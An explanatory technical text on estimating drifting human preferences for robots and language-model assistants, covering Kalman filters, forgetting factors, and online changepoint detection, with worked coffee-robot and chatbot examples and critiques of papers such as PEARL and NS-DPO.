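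Losey and O'Malley (2018), in *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections*, describe another use for the covariance. A person pushes the robot's arm away from a laptop, and a table happens to be nearby, so the robot learns to avoid both. With only an estimate, the robot would avoid the table from then on. The covariance shows that the robot is confident about the laptop but unsure about the table, so it can seek a correction that clarifies whether to avoid the table, or keep clear of it when nobody is there to correct the robot.

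This record is more useful when the weights drift, because Q adds uncertainty to every weight at every step, while evidence reduces uncertainty only about the weights it bears on. If a month passes without a choice that depends on speed, the variance of the speed weight grows, and the next relevant choice moves the estimate of that weight further.

### Choices instead of dials

People usually choose between options rather than set a dial, so each observation is a yes or a no. Let z be the detour's score minus the direct path's score, which is 1.1 for type A. The Bradley-Terry formula uses an S-shaped curve to convert z into the probability that the person chooses the detour. Multiplying a bell curve by an S-shaped curve does not produce another bell curve, so the Kalman filter's exact update no longer applies.

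The extended Kalman filter replaces the S-curve with a straight line that touches it at the current estimate. The line's slope is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of the detour. Duran-Martin describes a version for yes-or-no data that also uses p(1 − p) as the observation noise, because it is the variance of a yes-or-no outcome with probability p.

If the estimate is z = 1.1 with predicted variance 0.5, the predicted probability of a detour is p = 0.75 and the gain is 0.457. Observing a detour gives a surprise of 0.25 and raises the estimate to 1.21, while observing a direct choice gives a surprise of −0.75 and lowers it to 0.76. The variance falls only from 0.5 to 0.457 in either case.

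One such choice gives about as much information as a dial reading with an error variance of 1/(p(1 − p)), which is 5.3 at p = 0.75. The variance is lowest, at 4, when the person likes the options equally, and it rises to 21 when they would pick one of them 95 per cent of the time. For the same drift of q = 0.01 per step, a filter that learns from choices at p = 0.75 therefore has to adapt more slowly than one that reads a dial. The influence of old evidence halves every 16 choices instead of every seven readings.

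Statisticians who rate chess players have the same problem, because a game compares two players whose skills change. *A State-Space Perspective on Modelling and Inference for Online Skill Rating* (2023) points out that in a Bradley-Terry model with fixed skills, the uncertainty about a player's skill keeps shrinking as the career goes on, and argues for letting skills change over time. The idea predates its use for rewards. *A Spectral Approach for the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model* (2023) credits Fahrmeir and Tutz with the first time-varying version in 1994 and mentions the Glicko rating system, which uses Bayesian updates, as a later one.

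Physical corrections cause a different difficulty. The person has a path in mind, and that path depends on the weights through a planner, the procedure that finds the best path for given weights. If only the detour and the direct path are available, the best path is the detour whenever θ₁ is larger than θ₂. A small change in the weights usually leaves the best path the same, but it can switch the best path when θ₁ and θ₂ are nearly equal. The extended filter approximates this relationship with a straight line, which fits it badly. Where the line's slope is zero, a correction doesn't change the filter's estimate of the weights.

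An unscented Kalman filter does not need to compute derivatives. It runs the planner at a few values of θ spread around the estimate (typically five when there are two weights) and calculates the gain from how the resulting features vary with θ. It still summarises the belief as a single Gaussian.

A particle filter also drops the assumption of a bell curve. It keeps, say, a thousand guesses at θ. The predict step moves each guess by a random amount, and the update step weights each guess by the probability of the person's choice under that guess. The filter then draws a new set of guesses in proportion to these weights. The guesses can form two separate clusters, one describing a careful person and the other a hurried person. A Kalman filter would place its estimate between them and describe a person who is neither. A particle filter can require a lot of computation, because the number of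 guesses needed tends to grow very quickly with the number of reward weights.

### Wandering or coming back

A random walk never returns anywhere in particular. For moods and habits it may be more natural to assume that the weight is pulled towards a long-run mean μ:

θₜ = μ + φ × (θₜ₋₁ − μ) + wₜ, with φ between 0 and 1

The predict step then moves the estimate as well as the variance:

m⁻ = μ + φ × (m − μ), and P = φ² × V + q

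With φ = 0.95, half of any departure from the mean disappears in about two weeks. The two assumptions differ most when the person is away. Suppose both filters have an estimate of 3.2 with variance 0.095, the long-run mean is 2.0, and the dial then sends nothing for a month.

| | Random walk | Return to a mean |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate after 30 days | 3.2 | 2.26 |
| Variance after 30 days | 0.395 | 0.102 |
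| Gain on the next reading | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Variance after a year | 3.75 | 0.103 |

After a month without new data, the random-walk filter has the same estimate as before but more uncertainty, so the next observation will change it more. The mean-reverting filter's estimate has mostly returned to the person's usual preference, with about as much uncertainty as before. After a year without data, the random-walk filter's uncertainty is wide enough to include implausible preferences, such as a negative weight on clearance, which would mean that the person wants the coffee close to the laptop.

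The mean-reverting filter cannot fully follow a permanent change in the person. Suppose the weight stays at 3.2 and the dial averages 3.2 every day from now on. With μ = 2.0, the estimate settles at about 2.68 because each predict step pulls it back towards a mean that no longer applies. To fix this, the designer would have to let μ drift too, but more slowly.

*Pairwise Comparisons with Flexible Time-Dynamics* (2019) treats the random walk as one of a large family of assumptions about how scores move, many of which a Kalman-style filter can handle. *PEARL* (2026) rejects drift at a constant rate as unrealistic, arguing that preferences change for a while and then stabilise, so its simulated users move to reversed preferences over three rounds and stay there for the remaining seven. That seems plausible for someone who has moved house or taken up a new hobby, but the simulation assumes that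 preferences settle, so it can't be evidence that people behave this way.

### A gain in place of a learning rate

Before Losey and O'Malley, robots that learned from corrections typically used the preference perceptron, which has the same form as Losey and colleagues' rule for pushes:

new m = m + α × (features of the corrected path − features of the robot's path)

The rule uses a single learning rate α for every weight and does not track uncertainty. Losey and O'Malley derived a rule of almost the same form from a Kalman filter.

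They begin with a random walk for the weights, θₜ = θₜ₋₁ + wₜ, and describe preferences as "noisily constant". The noise is there because people may not know exactly what they want and may alter it unintentionally from one correction to the next. The observation is the list of features of the corrected path:

features of the corrected path = features of the best path for θₜ + vₜ

The error vₜ reflects how hard it is to guide a robot arm precisely. The filter linearises the relationship between the weights and the best path's features using a matrix H, which gives the change in those features for a small change in each weight. The gain then follows from the vector formula above, with P = V + Q.

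The surprise in a Kalman filter is the observation minus the prediction. Here the prediction is the features of the best path for the current estimate, and that is the path the robot has just shown. So the update becomes

new m = m + K × (features of the corrected path − features of the robot's path)

The bracketed term is the same as in the perceptron, but the matrix K replaces α. K can move an uncertain weight further than a well-known one, and it can adjust the table weight after a push that mainly concerned the laptop. The formula new V = (I − KH)P gives the updated uncertainty. Since this uncertainty doesn't depend on what the person does next, the robot can work out in advance which arrangement of laptop and table it would learn the most from.

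Losey and O'Malley tested the rule, in its unscented form, in simulation. The robot carried coffee in 48 arrangements of laptop, table and starting position. The simulated person corrected only the worst point of each path, which violates the filter's assumption of unbiased Gaussian errors. Over 100 runs, the filter's estimates approached the true weights faster than the perceptron's, and the robot lost less reward when it planned with them. They set the perceptron's α at each step to the average of the diagonal of the filter's gain matrix K, so the advantage probably comes from how K divides a correction among the weights rather than from larger steps. Choosing the arrangements helped most when the robot already knew one weight well and the other badly.

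The true weights stayed at +1 and −1 in every run, so the simulations don't test whether the process noise lets the robot follow a person whose weights change. They do support keeping a covariance matrix, even with biased corrections.

### A reward model with thousands of weights

Reward models in current work are often neural networks, and a covariance matrix for all their parameters would be far too large. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, avoid this problem with a method called PreferenceEKF. They briefly train a small network on eight labelled comparisons, record how its parameters move, and use that record to pick 200 directions. An extended Kalman filter then tracks only the position along those directions. Each new answer updates the belief once, without retraining on old answers.

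The tests of PreferenceEKF covered 12 simulated control tasks, such as running, twirling a pen and finding a way through a maze. An artificial annotator made 60 comparisons between clips and got about one in ten wrong. PreferenceEKF predicted held-out comparisons better than three of the four alternative methods and about as well as the fourth, a sampling method that took 780 minutes, compared with 12 for PreferenceEKF. Despite the differences in prediction accuracy, control policies trained on the different reward models performed about equally well.

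The annotator's rewards were fixed, yet the filter has process noise of 0.0001 per step in each direction. Zhou and Biyik explain this noise as a weak regulariser that keeps the network from fitting its past answers too closely. Over 60 answers it adds 0.006 to a starting variance of 0.07, so as a drift prior it implies that the person hardly changes. Tiny values made the calculations unstable, and much larger ones stopped the model from learning at all. The larger values probably failed because process noise adds uncertainty in all 200 directions at every step, while one yes-or-no answer reduces it in only one.

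Duran-Martin found something similar when training a small network to separate two classes of points that never changed. Without process noise, accuracy reached about 100 per cent but later declined as numerical errors built up, whereas it stayed high with process noise of 0.00001. A published value of q may therefore have been chosen to keep an algorithm stable, and is little evidence of how fast anyone's preferences change.

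PreferenceEKF would need changes before it could follow a drifting person. Its observation noise is a constant 0.07 instead of p(1 − p), and the S-curve is nearly flat when the filter is confident, so an answer that contradicts a confident prediction barely changes the estimate. In the coffee example with variance 0.5, an answer that contradicts a 75 per cent prediction would move z by 0.80, but one that contradicts a 99 per cent prediction would move it by only 0.07. With p(1 − p) as the noise, the second answer would move it by 0.49. Constant noise protects a fixed reward model against mislabelled answers, but it also reduces the effect of answers that would show that the person has changed.

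The method also did poorly on labels from a crowd of real people, as did all the methods it was compared with. Zhou and Biyik attribute this to annotators wanting different things, which a single bell curve can't represent, and suggest particle filters as a possible remedy.

### Goals that move, without process noise

*Online Intention Prediction via Control-Informed Learning* (Zhou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tests a filter on a moving target, although the target is a drone's destination rather than a person's preference. The filter uses the drone's observed flight to estimate its destination, along with unknown properties such as its mass. The destination can be any point, so the filter needs no list of candidates.

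The update is a Kalman update with no process noise, so the predict step leaves the variance unchanged. The method adapts through a memory window. At each step it takes the drone's observed position from a fixed number of steps ago, predicts the flight from there using the current estimate, and uses the error in the predicted present position to correct the estimate. Observations from before the window no longer affect the prediction. A longer window averages out more noise but takes longer to drop the old goal, which is much the same tradeoff as in choosing q.

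In simulated flights with two or three changes of destination, the error rose at each change and then fell quickly. The same filter without the window failed to settle. Over 100 random cases, the window also gave lower average errors, though both versions did poorly when the destination changed again before they had adjusted. The method also worked in real time in a test with a real drone, but the destination stayed fixed.

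These changes were abrupt, and the evidence was far better than an assistant usually gets. The filter received the drone's full position and motion with little noise, and the drone flew the best route to its goal, whereas a careful coffee drinker takes the wrong path one time in four. The window also doesn't restore the uncertainty that the filter has lost. Without process noise the variance can only shrink, so over a much longer run the gain should decline and the filter should take longer to find each new destination. Flights with two or three changes are too short to test this.

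## Can a forgetting factor replace a model of drift?

Like the drone tracker with its memory window, many preference learners don't model how their target moves. They estimate the reward parameter as if it were fixed, but give recent evidence more weight.

A sliding window does this abruptly, by averaging the last W readings equally and ignoring the rest. Exponential forgetting does it gradually. Each time a new reading arrives, it multiplies the weight of all earlier readings by a forgetting factor λ. With λ = 0.95, the newest reading has weight 1, the one before it 0.95, and one from 20 readings ago 0.36. The weights add up to

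1 + λ + λ² + λ³ + … = 1/(1 − λ)

With a forgetting factor λ, the weights on the readings approach a total of 1/(1 − λ) as readings accumulate. This total is the effective memory, which is 20 readings for λ = 0.95 and 100 for λ = 0.99. Exponential forgetting needs only two running totals, one of the weighted readings and one of the weights. A sliding window of W readings has to store all of them so that it can drop the oldest.

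A window of 39 readings averages out errors as well as a forgetting factor of λ = 0.95, and its evidence has the same average age, but the two respond differently to a jump. Suppose the coffee drinker's weight on clearance drops overnight from 3.2 to 1.0. The exponential average covers half the distance in 14 readings, and the window takes 20. The window covers the full distance by the 39th reading, when the exponential average still has 14 per cent to go.

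### The drift prior inside λ

The predict step of a Kalman filter adds process noise q to the variance. Forgetting divides the variance by λ instead, and leaves the update step as it was:

P = V/λ

The update step adds the precision of the prediction, λ/V, to the precision of the reading, 1/r. Once the variance has settled, it is the same before and after each round, so

1/V = λ/V + 1/r, which gives V = (1 − λ) × r

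Since this variance equals K × r, the steady gain is K = 1 − λ. With λ = 0.95, the filter moves its estimate by 5 per cent of each prediction error.

An ordinary Kalman filter has the same steady gain if its q equals the amount that the division adds, V/λ − V:

q = r × (1 − λ)²/λ

For r = 1 and λ = 0.905, the matching drift variance is 0.01, as in the earlier dial example, and the two filters give the same estimates once they have settled. Choosing λ therefore means choosing a drift prior, even if unintentionally. The implied typical daily step in the person's weight is roughly 1 − λ times the typical error of a dial reading, so a λ of 0.95 implies a step of about a twentieth of that error.

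This implied prior is an assumption about a person, yet it depends on the quality of the dial. If a new dial has four times the error variance, the Kalman filter with q = 0.01 lowers its gain from 0.095 to 0.049. The forgetting filter keeps its gain at 0.095 and so follows more of the dial's errors, as if the person had started to drift faster.

Forgetting also works on a list of reward types. Dividing a bell curve's variance by λ is the same as raising the curve to the power λ and rescaling it, and an assistant can do that to any belief. With two types, this multiplies the log odds by λ. In the coffee example with λ = 0.95, a long run of detours brings the odds for type A to 3²⁰ to 1, because the effective memory is 20 choices. If the person then takes the direct path every time, the belief in type A falls below one half at the fourteenth choice. With the hidden Markov model and κ = 0.95,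 this took three choices.

A λ of 0.79 would also need only three, and it would cap the odds at about 190 to 1. Forgetting can therefore react as fast as a hidden Markov model, but the same number has a very different effect as a λ than as a κ. Forgetting also pulls the belief towards equal probabilities for all types, so it can't represent a driver who is more likely to go from defensive to neutral than from defensive to aggressive.

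### A constant learning rate

The simplest learner that never stops adapting moves its estimate by a fixed fraction α of each surprise:

new m = m + α × (y − m)

A learner with a constant learning rate α gives a reading from k steps ago a weight of α(1 − α)ᵏ, which is exponential forgetting with λ = 1 − α. It differs from a forgetting filter only at the start. With λ = 0.95 and no initial information, the filter has gains of 1, 0.51 and 0.35 on its first three readings and later settles at 0.05. The learner with α = 0.05 moves its estimate 5 per cent of the way to each reading from the start, so it needs 14 readings to halve the error from a bad starting guess.

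Engineers use tracking analysis to work out how far the estimate from a continually adjusting rule falls behind a moving target. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) includes such an analysis for inverse reinforcement learning. Its example is an adversary's sensor, such as a radar that adapts its settings to maximise a reward. An observer estimates the changing reward function from the settings the radar tries and from noisy gradients, which show how steeply the reward rises or falls around each setting. The coffee robot has much weaker evidence. A person's choice of the detour suggests that it scores higher than the direct path, but doesn't show how the score would change if the path moved slightly to the left.

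### When no evidence arrives

Dividing by λ has the known fault that the variance grows exponentially when the evidence stops. In the earlier example of a silent dial, the random-walk filter's variance rose from 0.095 to 0.395 in a month and to 3.75 in a year. Dividing by 0.905 every day would raise it to 1.9 in a month and about 630 trillion in a year.

The designer can prevent this by applying λ only when a reading arrives. However, the problem returns with more than one weight, because a choice between the detour and the direct path gives information only about the difference θ₁ − θ₂. At each cup, the filter divides every variance by λ, and the choice then reduces only the variance of the difference. If the sum θ₁ + θ₂ starts with a variance of 2 and λ is 0.95, its variance is 338 after 100 cups. With a random walk and q = 0.01 for each weight, it would be 4.

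Engineers call this wind-up. The robot does well as long as it faces the same two paths. When it finally receives evidence about the sum, the gain is close to 1, so a single unreliable report almost completely determines the new estimate.

### Forgetting in one direction

Directional forgetting raises uncertainty only in the direction the new evidence informs. In the coffee example, the filter would inflate the variance of θ₁ − θ₂ before each choice and leave the variance of the sum at 2. *PEARL* traces the method to 1984 work by Kulhavý and Kárný on slowly varying parameters in linear systems.

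Directional forgetting also implies a strange drift prior, in which a weight changes only while the assistant is receiving evidence about it. If the robot learned the speed weight well last winter and no choice has depended on speed since, directional forgetting leaves last winter's confidence intact. A random walk would have made the robot a little less sure every month, which seems more sensible. Directional forgetting thus understates the uncertainty about wants the assistant hasn't observed lately, while uniform forgetting exaggerates it. A cruder remedy is to forget uniformly but cap the variance at its value before any evidence arrived.

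### Old comparisons in a language model's training data

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, apply exponential forgetting to the fine-tuning of language models. They start from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers where someone has marked the better one. DPO needs no separate reward model, because it reads a reward off the language model itself:

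reward of an answer = τ × log(its probability under the new model / its probability under the starting model)

Here τ is a constant that controls how far the new model may move from the starting one. The formula omits a term that is the same for both answers, because it cancels in the difference between their rewards. DPO puts this difference into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjusts the model to make the marked answers the likely winners. The new version, non-stationary DPO (NS-DPO), multiplies each pair's contribution to the training loss by λ^(T − t − 1), where t is the time of the comparison and T is the present. Son and colleagues write the forgetting factor λ as γ.

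Their analysis splits the error in the learned weights into a learning part, which comes from having too few comparisons, and a tracking part, which comes from comparisons that reflect a former preference. More forgetting increases the first and reduces the second. They balance the two with

λ = 1 − √(B/(d × T))

where d is the number of weights and B is a limit on the total distance the weights travel over T steps. The designer must know B in advance, so the rule still needs an assumption about drift.

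Son and colleagues first tested NS-DPO on artificial data with eight weights and 20 comparisons at each of 100 steps. The weights stayed fixed for 33 steps, rotated to new values over the next 33, and then stayed fixed again. Ordinary DPO did worst. NS-DPO and a sliding window ended up about equally accurate, though NS-DPO needed less training. Its final accuracy was much the same for any λ between 0.5 and 0.9. The choice of λ may have mattered little because the drift ended 34 steps before the test. By then, even λ = 0.9 counts a comparison from before the drift ended less than 3 per cent as much as the newest one. Weights that were still changing at the end would have been a harder test of λ.

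The larger experiments fine-tuned Llama 2, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, on three datasets with simulated drift. In one dataset, answers to questions about global issues shifted gradually from typical American opinions to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil. NS-DPO predicted the final preferences more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 55 per cent for ordinary DPO. Adding each comparison's date to the prompt barely helped.

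In the second dataset, one reward model labelled the pairs up to a certain step and a different one labelled the rest. In the third, the labels switched from favouring helpfulness to favouring safety. Ordinary DPO fell behind NS-DPO by as much as 20 percentage points when the switch came late and reversed most of the labels, because few up-to-date pairs were left to learn from. When the drift was small or absent, NS-DPO did as well as ordinary DPO.

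For the helpfulness and safety data, Son and colleagues calculated λ from the true time of the switch. A switch at step 51 gives 0.906 and one at step 81 gives 0.76, so in both cases the outdated pairs get almost no weight. An assistant would not know when the switch happened, so these results show how much forgetting can help once the time of the change is known. The tests on the other two datasets are fairer because they used a fixed λ of 0.95, but they used reward models and national averages in place of people who change their minds.

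### Too little forgetting and too much

In *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models*, Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues (2025) study an agent trained in advance for a family of reward functions. Each reward function is a weighted sum of 50 learned features, so the agent can act well as soon as it knows the weights. With their method, OpTI-BFM, the agent estimates the weights by least squares from the rewards it receives, and acts on the most favourable weights that still fit the evidence. A variant for changing rewards discounts old observations by a forgetting factor, ρ.

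They tested the variant on a simulated two-legged walker in a single run of 30,000 steps. The reward was highest when the walker moved at a target speed. The target stayed constant while the agent learned it, then rose gradually in one task and fell in the other. With λ = 1 the agent struggled to follow the new speeds. It followed them more closely with a smaller λ, but when λ was too small its uncertainty stayed high and it could settle into poor behaviour.

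The number of weights probably sets the lower limit on λ. With λ = 0.9, the effective memory is 10 observations, which is too few to determine 50 weights. Successive steps of a walk also resemble each other, so the agent would need considerably more than 50 observations. An assistant that tracks only clearance and speed can therefore forget much faster than one that tracks many preferences.

OpTI-BFM avoids wind-up because its least-squares formula includes a fixed penalty on large weights. Forgetting discounts old data but not the penalty, so the uncertainty can rise back to its starting level but no higher. The test is still easier than the problem an assistant faces, because the simulator provides the reward at every step and a person doesn't.

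### Restoring uncertainty where predictions fail

A person's tastes may change in one respect and stay the same in others. *PEARL* gives the example of a user who now wants detailed answers instead of concise ones but cares just as much about accuracy. Uniform forgetting discards what the assistant knows about both preferences. *PEARL* proposes a form of directional forgetting that responds to errors. Its system chooses one of several answers to show a user and sees the user's rating of only that answer.

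A small neural network turns the user and the answer into a list of 128 features, g, and predicts the rating on a scale from 0 to 1. A matrix V records the uncertainty in each direction of the feature space. The system also keeps a running average ε of the size of its recent errors for each user. If e is the rating minus the prediction, the steps after each rating are:

1. Shrink: V ← V − V g gᵀ V / (1 + gᵀ V g)
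2. Grow, if |e| > ε and ε > 0.05: V ← V + η × e² × g gᵀ, with η = 0.01
3. Cap: reduce any uncertainty in V that exceeds its starting level
4. Average: ε ← 0.3 × ε + 0.7 × |e|

The first step is the Kalman variance update with r = 1 and no process noise. The second, which *PEARL* calls injection, resembles adding process noise only along g, in an amount that depends on the surprise. The cap prevents wind-up, in which the variance grows without bound.

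To choose an answer, the system adds a bonus of 4 × ε × √(gᵀ V g) to each predicted rating and picks the highest total. It therefore explores more with users it predicts badly, and favours answers it is unsure about. V affects only this bonus. The predictions change when the system retrains the network on at most the latest 2,000 ratings, so *PEARL* also relies on a sliding window. The system rebuilds V at each retraining, which presumably discards the injected uncertainty.

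*PEARL* supports the design with several propositions. One concerns policies that keep using a reward model fixed before the change. If a fraction f of users reverse their preferences and each mistake causes an average loss of Δ, such a policy loses at least f × Δ per interaction for as long as it runs. This result doesn't count against a forgetting factor, because a filter that uses one keeps learning.

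Another proposition is that no fixed exploration rate is best for both stable and changing users. This is plausible, because exploration wastes interactions on a stable user, while a system that never explores recovers slowly after a change. But the proof is weak. It derives an upper bound on the loss from exploration per interaction, then treats it as a lower bound. It also requires the uncertainty to stay high for stable users, whereas a later proof in *PEARL* relies on that uncertainty shrinking to zero as ratings accumulate.

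If a preference changes in 5 of 128 directions, and uncertainty is roughly equal in all of them, uniform forgetting has to add about 25 times as much total uncertainty as directional forgetting to achieve the same increase in those five. This doesn't mean that uniform forgetting loses 25 times as much reward.

### The results on PRISM

The main test uses PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people rated answers from 21 language models. The researchers kept 5,011 interactions where a person had rated four answers and the ratings differed clearly. They trained the network on half of each person's data, then reversed all the ratings of a randomly chosen share of users, so that the best answer became the worst. The table gives the average rating of the chosen answers on the tenth pass through the data.

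| Method | No users reversed | 25% reversed | 50% reversed | 75% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PEARL* | 0.681 | 0.651 | 0.641 | 0.667 |
| Same, without injection | – | 0.649 | 0.616 | 0.640 |
| Greedy (learns, never explores) | 0.684 | 0.631 | 0.601 | 0.621 |
| Frozen model | 0.664 | 0.604 | 0.541 | 0.480 |
| Random choice | 0.554 | 0.548 | 0.542 | 0.537 |

With half the users reversed, *PEARL* leads the greedy method by 4.0 points (hundredths of the rating scale), 2.5 of which come from injection. The lead is 2.8 points in a second analysis of the same condition in *PEARL*, and 2.1 and 2.4 points under looser rules for selecting interactions. When the reversal happens gradually over three passes, injection adds only 0.2 points.

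Results from the tenth pass favor any method that explores, because the system sees the same interactions again and can use what it learned from them. A real user has each conversation only once. On the first pass, the greedy method was 1.3 points ahead when a quarter of users were reversed, and there was no significant difference when half were. *PEARL* led clearly, by 4.7 points, only when three quarters were reversed.

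With half the users reversed, the methods that forget uniformly scored 3 to 10 points below *PEARL*. Sliding windows of 200, 500 and 1,000 interactions scored 0.544, 0.547 and 0.560. A forgetting factor of 0.99 scored 0.581, and one of 0.999 scored 0.614, about the same as no forgetting. *PEARL* concludes that there is "no middle ground" between forgetting too little and too much, but it tested no factor between 0.99 and 0.999. The window scores were also still rising at the largest size.

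Uniform forgetting also did badly because all the users share one matrix V, and everyone's interactions count towards its memory. With a λ of 0.99, that memory covers about 100 interactions from a pool of more than a thousand users, so a user's last rating has usually faded by the time that user returns. An assistant that counts only one person's choices would not have this problem, so the PRISM results are weak evidence against using a plain forgetting factor for a single user.

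The experiment also doesn't create the kind of change *PEARL* is meant for, in which people change in only some respects, because the researchers reversed everything about each affected user's ratings. They found that users who say they care strongly about helpfulness, fluency or factual accuracy are harder to predict after the reversal, with correlations between 0.13 and 0.18. Since the researchers imposed the reversal, this shows which stated preferences are reflected in people's ratings, but it is little evidence of which ones change over time.

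### Can it detect a change in one interaction?

*PEARL* claims to detect a changed preference after a single interaction, based on a lemma about the running average ε. If every error after the change is at least δ, ε is at least δ × (1 − 0.3ⁿ) after n interactions. After one interaction this bound is 0.7δ, which is more than half of δ, and *PEARL* counts this as detection. It describes the one-interaction delay as empirically confirmed, but cites only the lemma as confirmation.

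The lemma is correct, but it follows directly from giving the newest error a weight of 0.7. One careless rating by someone who hasn't changed raises ε just as quickly. *PEARL* doesn't report a false-alarm rate, and a detection delay means little without one, since a detector that sounded an alarm after every rating would have no delay.

It does report that injection fires on about 40 per cent of interactions. Injection requires an error larger than the user's recent average, and ordinary noise often produces one. If prediction errors follow a bell curve around zero, about 42 per cent of them are larger than average in size even when nobody's preference changes. Suppose the robot correctly gives an unchanged type A coffee drinker a 0.75 probability of taking the detour. Its error is then 0.25 after a detour and 0.75 after a direct choice, so injection fires on every direct choice, or one cup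 in four.

Some of the injections in the experiment must have been appropriate, because half the users had been reversed and the system was wrong about them for some time. *PEARL* doesn't give separate injection rates for reversed and unreversed users, which would show whether injection distinguishes between them. A variant that injects uncertainty after every rating, surprising or not, scored 0.637, against 0.641 for the standard version. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from forgetting along the direction of the latest evidence, and very little from detecting that a user has changed.

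## How can a filter notice a sudden change of mind?

A settled Kalman filter adjusts its estimate by a fixed fraction of the difference between each reading and its prediction. When the coffee drinker's weight on clearance dropped overnight from 3.2 to 1.0, a filter with a gain of 0.095 needed seven readings to cover half the drop. During that week its estimate averaged readings from before and after the drop, so it moved toward 2, which describes a moderately careful person, even though the coffee drinker was never moderately careful.

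A larger gain shortens this period but makes the estimate less accurate the rest of the time. For the estimate to cover 90 per cent of the jump in three readings, the gain would have to be 0.54. While the weight stayed the same, the estimate would then scatter around it with about seven times the variance, because it would follow the dial's errors as closely as the jump.

Changepoint detection avoids this compromise by keeping several estimates. One uses all the evidence, and each of the others uses only the evidence since a possible jump. The filter gives more weight to the estimates that predicted the latest choices well.

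### Run length and hazard rate

Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, gave an exact way to detect sudden changes. They assume that the parameter stays constant between jumps and takes a fresh value from the prior at each jump. The filter can't observe the run length, which is the number of steps since the last jump, so it keeps a probability for every possible run length. For each one, it also keeps a separate belief about θ based only on the choices in that run.

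The hazard rate H is the assumed chance of a jump at each step. It can depend on how long the run has lasted:

H(τ) = P(a run lasts exactly τ steps) / P(a run lasts at least τ steps)

If H is constant, the average run lasts 1/H steps, and H plays the same role as 1 − κ in the hidden Markov model. An H that varies with the length of the run suits people with a routine. For a coffee drinker who alternates between five hurried weekdays and two careful weekend days, H would be 1/2 after the second day of a run, 1 after the fifth, and 0 after any other day.

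When a new choice arrives, each run either grows or ends. With a constant H, the filter computes

growth: weight of a continued run = its old weight × (1 − H) × P(new choice | earlier choices in the run)

reset: weight of a new run = total of all old weights × H × P(new choice | prior)

The filter divides each weight by the new total to get the probability of each run length. It then predicts the next choice by averaging the predictions for each run length, weighted by these probabilities.

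### Ten short answers, then long ones

Suppose a chatbot offers a user a short and a long answer to each question. The user picks the short one ten times and then starts picking the long one. To keep the arithmetic simple, the filter tracks the probability that the user picks the long answer, instead of the weight on length. It starts from a uniform Beta prior, which treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After s short and l long choices in a run, this prior gives

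P(next choice is long) = (l + 1) / (s + l + 2)

All the probability starts on the run of ten short choices. Just before each new choice, a jump can occur with probability 0.01, the hazard rate.

The old run predicted the first long answer with probability 1/12, so its weight becomes 0.99 × 1/12 = 0.0825. A new run predicts it with probability 1/2, so its weight is 0.01 × 1/2 = 0.005. The probability of a change is 0.005/(0.0825 + 0.005), or about 0.06.

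Before the second long choice, the old run contains one long choice among eleven, so it predicts another with probability 2/13. The run that began with the first long choice predicts another with probability 2/3. A jump might also have come between the two long choices, which adds a third run with a weight of 0.0875 × 0.01 × 1/2. At the third long choice, these three runs predict it with probabilities 3/14, 3/4 and 2/3, in order of age, and another possible jump adds a fourth run.

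| The run began with | Weight after 1 long choice | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first short choice | 0.0825 | 0.01257 | 0.00267 |
| The first long choice | 0.0050 | 0.00330 | 0.00245 |
| The second long choice | – | 0.00044 | 0.00029 |
| The third long choice | – | – | 0.00008 |
| Total | 0.0875 | 0.01630 | 0.00549 |
| Probability of a change | 0.057 | 0.229 | 0.514 |

After the third long choice, the averaged prediction gives the user a 54 per cent chance of picking the long answer next. A learner that assumed no change would predict 27 per cent (4/15). Both figures are compromises, but the filter keeps the two explanations separate, so later choices can show which is right. Two more long choices raise the probability of a change to 0.89. If the user had gone back to a short answer after the first long one, the probability of a change would have dropped from 0.06 to 0.03.

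A longer consistent record makes this filter react faster to a change, but makes a fixed-θ learner react more slowly. After 100 short choices in a row, one long choice raises the probability of a change to 0.34 and a second raises it to 0.95, because the earlier run made long answers look very unlikely. The filter reacts more slowly when the record is less consistent. If two of the first ten choices had been long, three more long ones would raise the probability of a change to only 0.12.

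Anyone who programs the method should check where it places the jump. Adams and MacKay's published algorithm places it after the newest choice, so the first long answer still counts as part of the old run. Starting from the same ten-step run, their algorithm gives 0.01, 0.04 and 0.12 instead of 0.06, 0.23 and 0.51.

The number of possible run lengths grows by one with every choice. Adams and MacKay suggest dropping the least likely ones once their combined probability falls below a threshold such as 0.0001. Mellor and Shapiro instead keep a fixed number of run lengths in *Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection* (2013). They choose at random which of the unlikely ones to discard, in a way that keeps each probability correct on average.

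Adams and MacKay tried the method on well-drilling measurements, share prices and the dates of coal-mining disasters. In the well data, the most likely run length dropped to zero at the visible shifts in the rock. Just afterwards, the uncertainty of the predictions rose, which it would not have done with an ordinary Kalman filter.

### What to keep after a jump

The reset rule assumes that a person's preferences after a jump are independent of those before it. This assumption is often tolerable for a single preference, but when there are many, the assistant discards everything it has learned about them even if only one has changed.

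A full reset can require many more readings than a partial one. Suppose an assistant tracks five separate preferences, each with a prior variance of 1, and learns about one at a time from readings with an error variance of 1. The assistant needs nine readings to bring the variance of one preference down to 0.1. If one preference jumps and the assistant resets all five, it needs 45 readings to recover, compared with nine if it resets only the one that jumped.

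Benchmarks for language-model assistants tend to model people as changing one thing at a time. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) tests what an assistant remembers about how its user likes to work with it. Each change event alters a single preference, and 20 of the 112 preferences change once over four simulated months. *EvoArena* (2026) generates each new preference from the previous one rather than independently of it, with reasons such as a new experience or a changed routine. Researchers wrote these changes, so the benchmarks reflect what their designers find plausible and don't measure how real preferences change.

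A partial reset needs a rule for what to keep. Mellor and Shapiro compare two such rules for a system that repeatedly chooses among several options with unknown pay-offs. Their global version has a single run length, and a jump resets the estimates for every option. Their per-option version gives each option its own run length. The global version can use every observation to detect a jump, and its run lengths looked more accurate in simulations where all the options changed together. The per-option version has less evidence for detecting each jump, but it keeps its estimates for the other options when one jumps.

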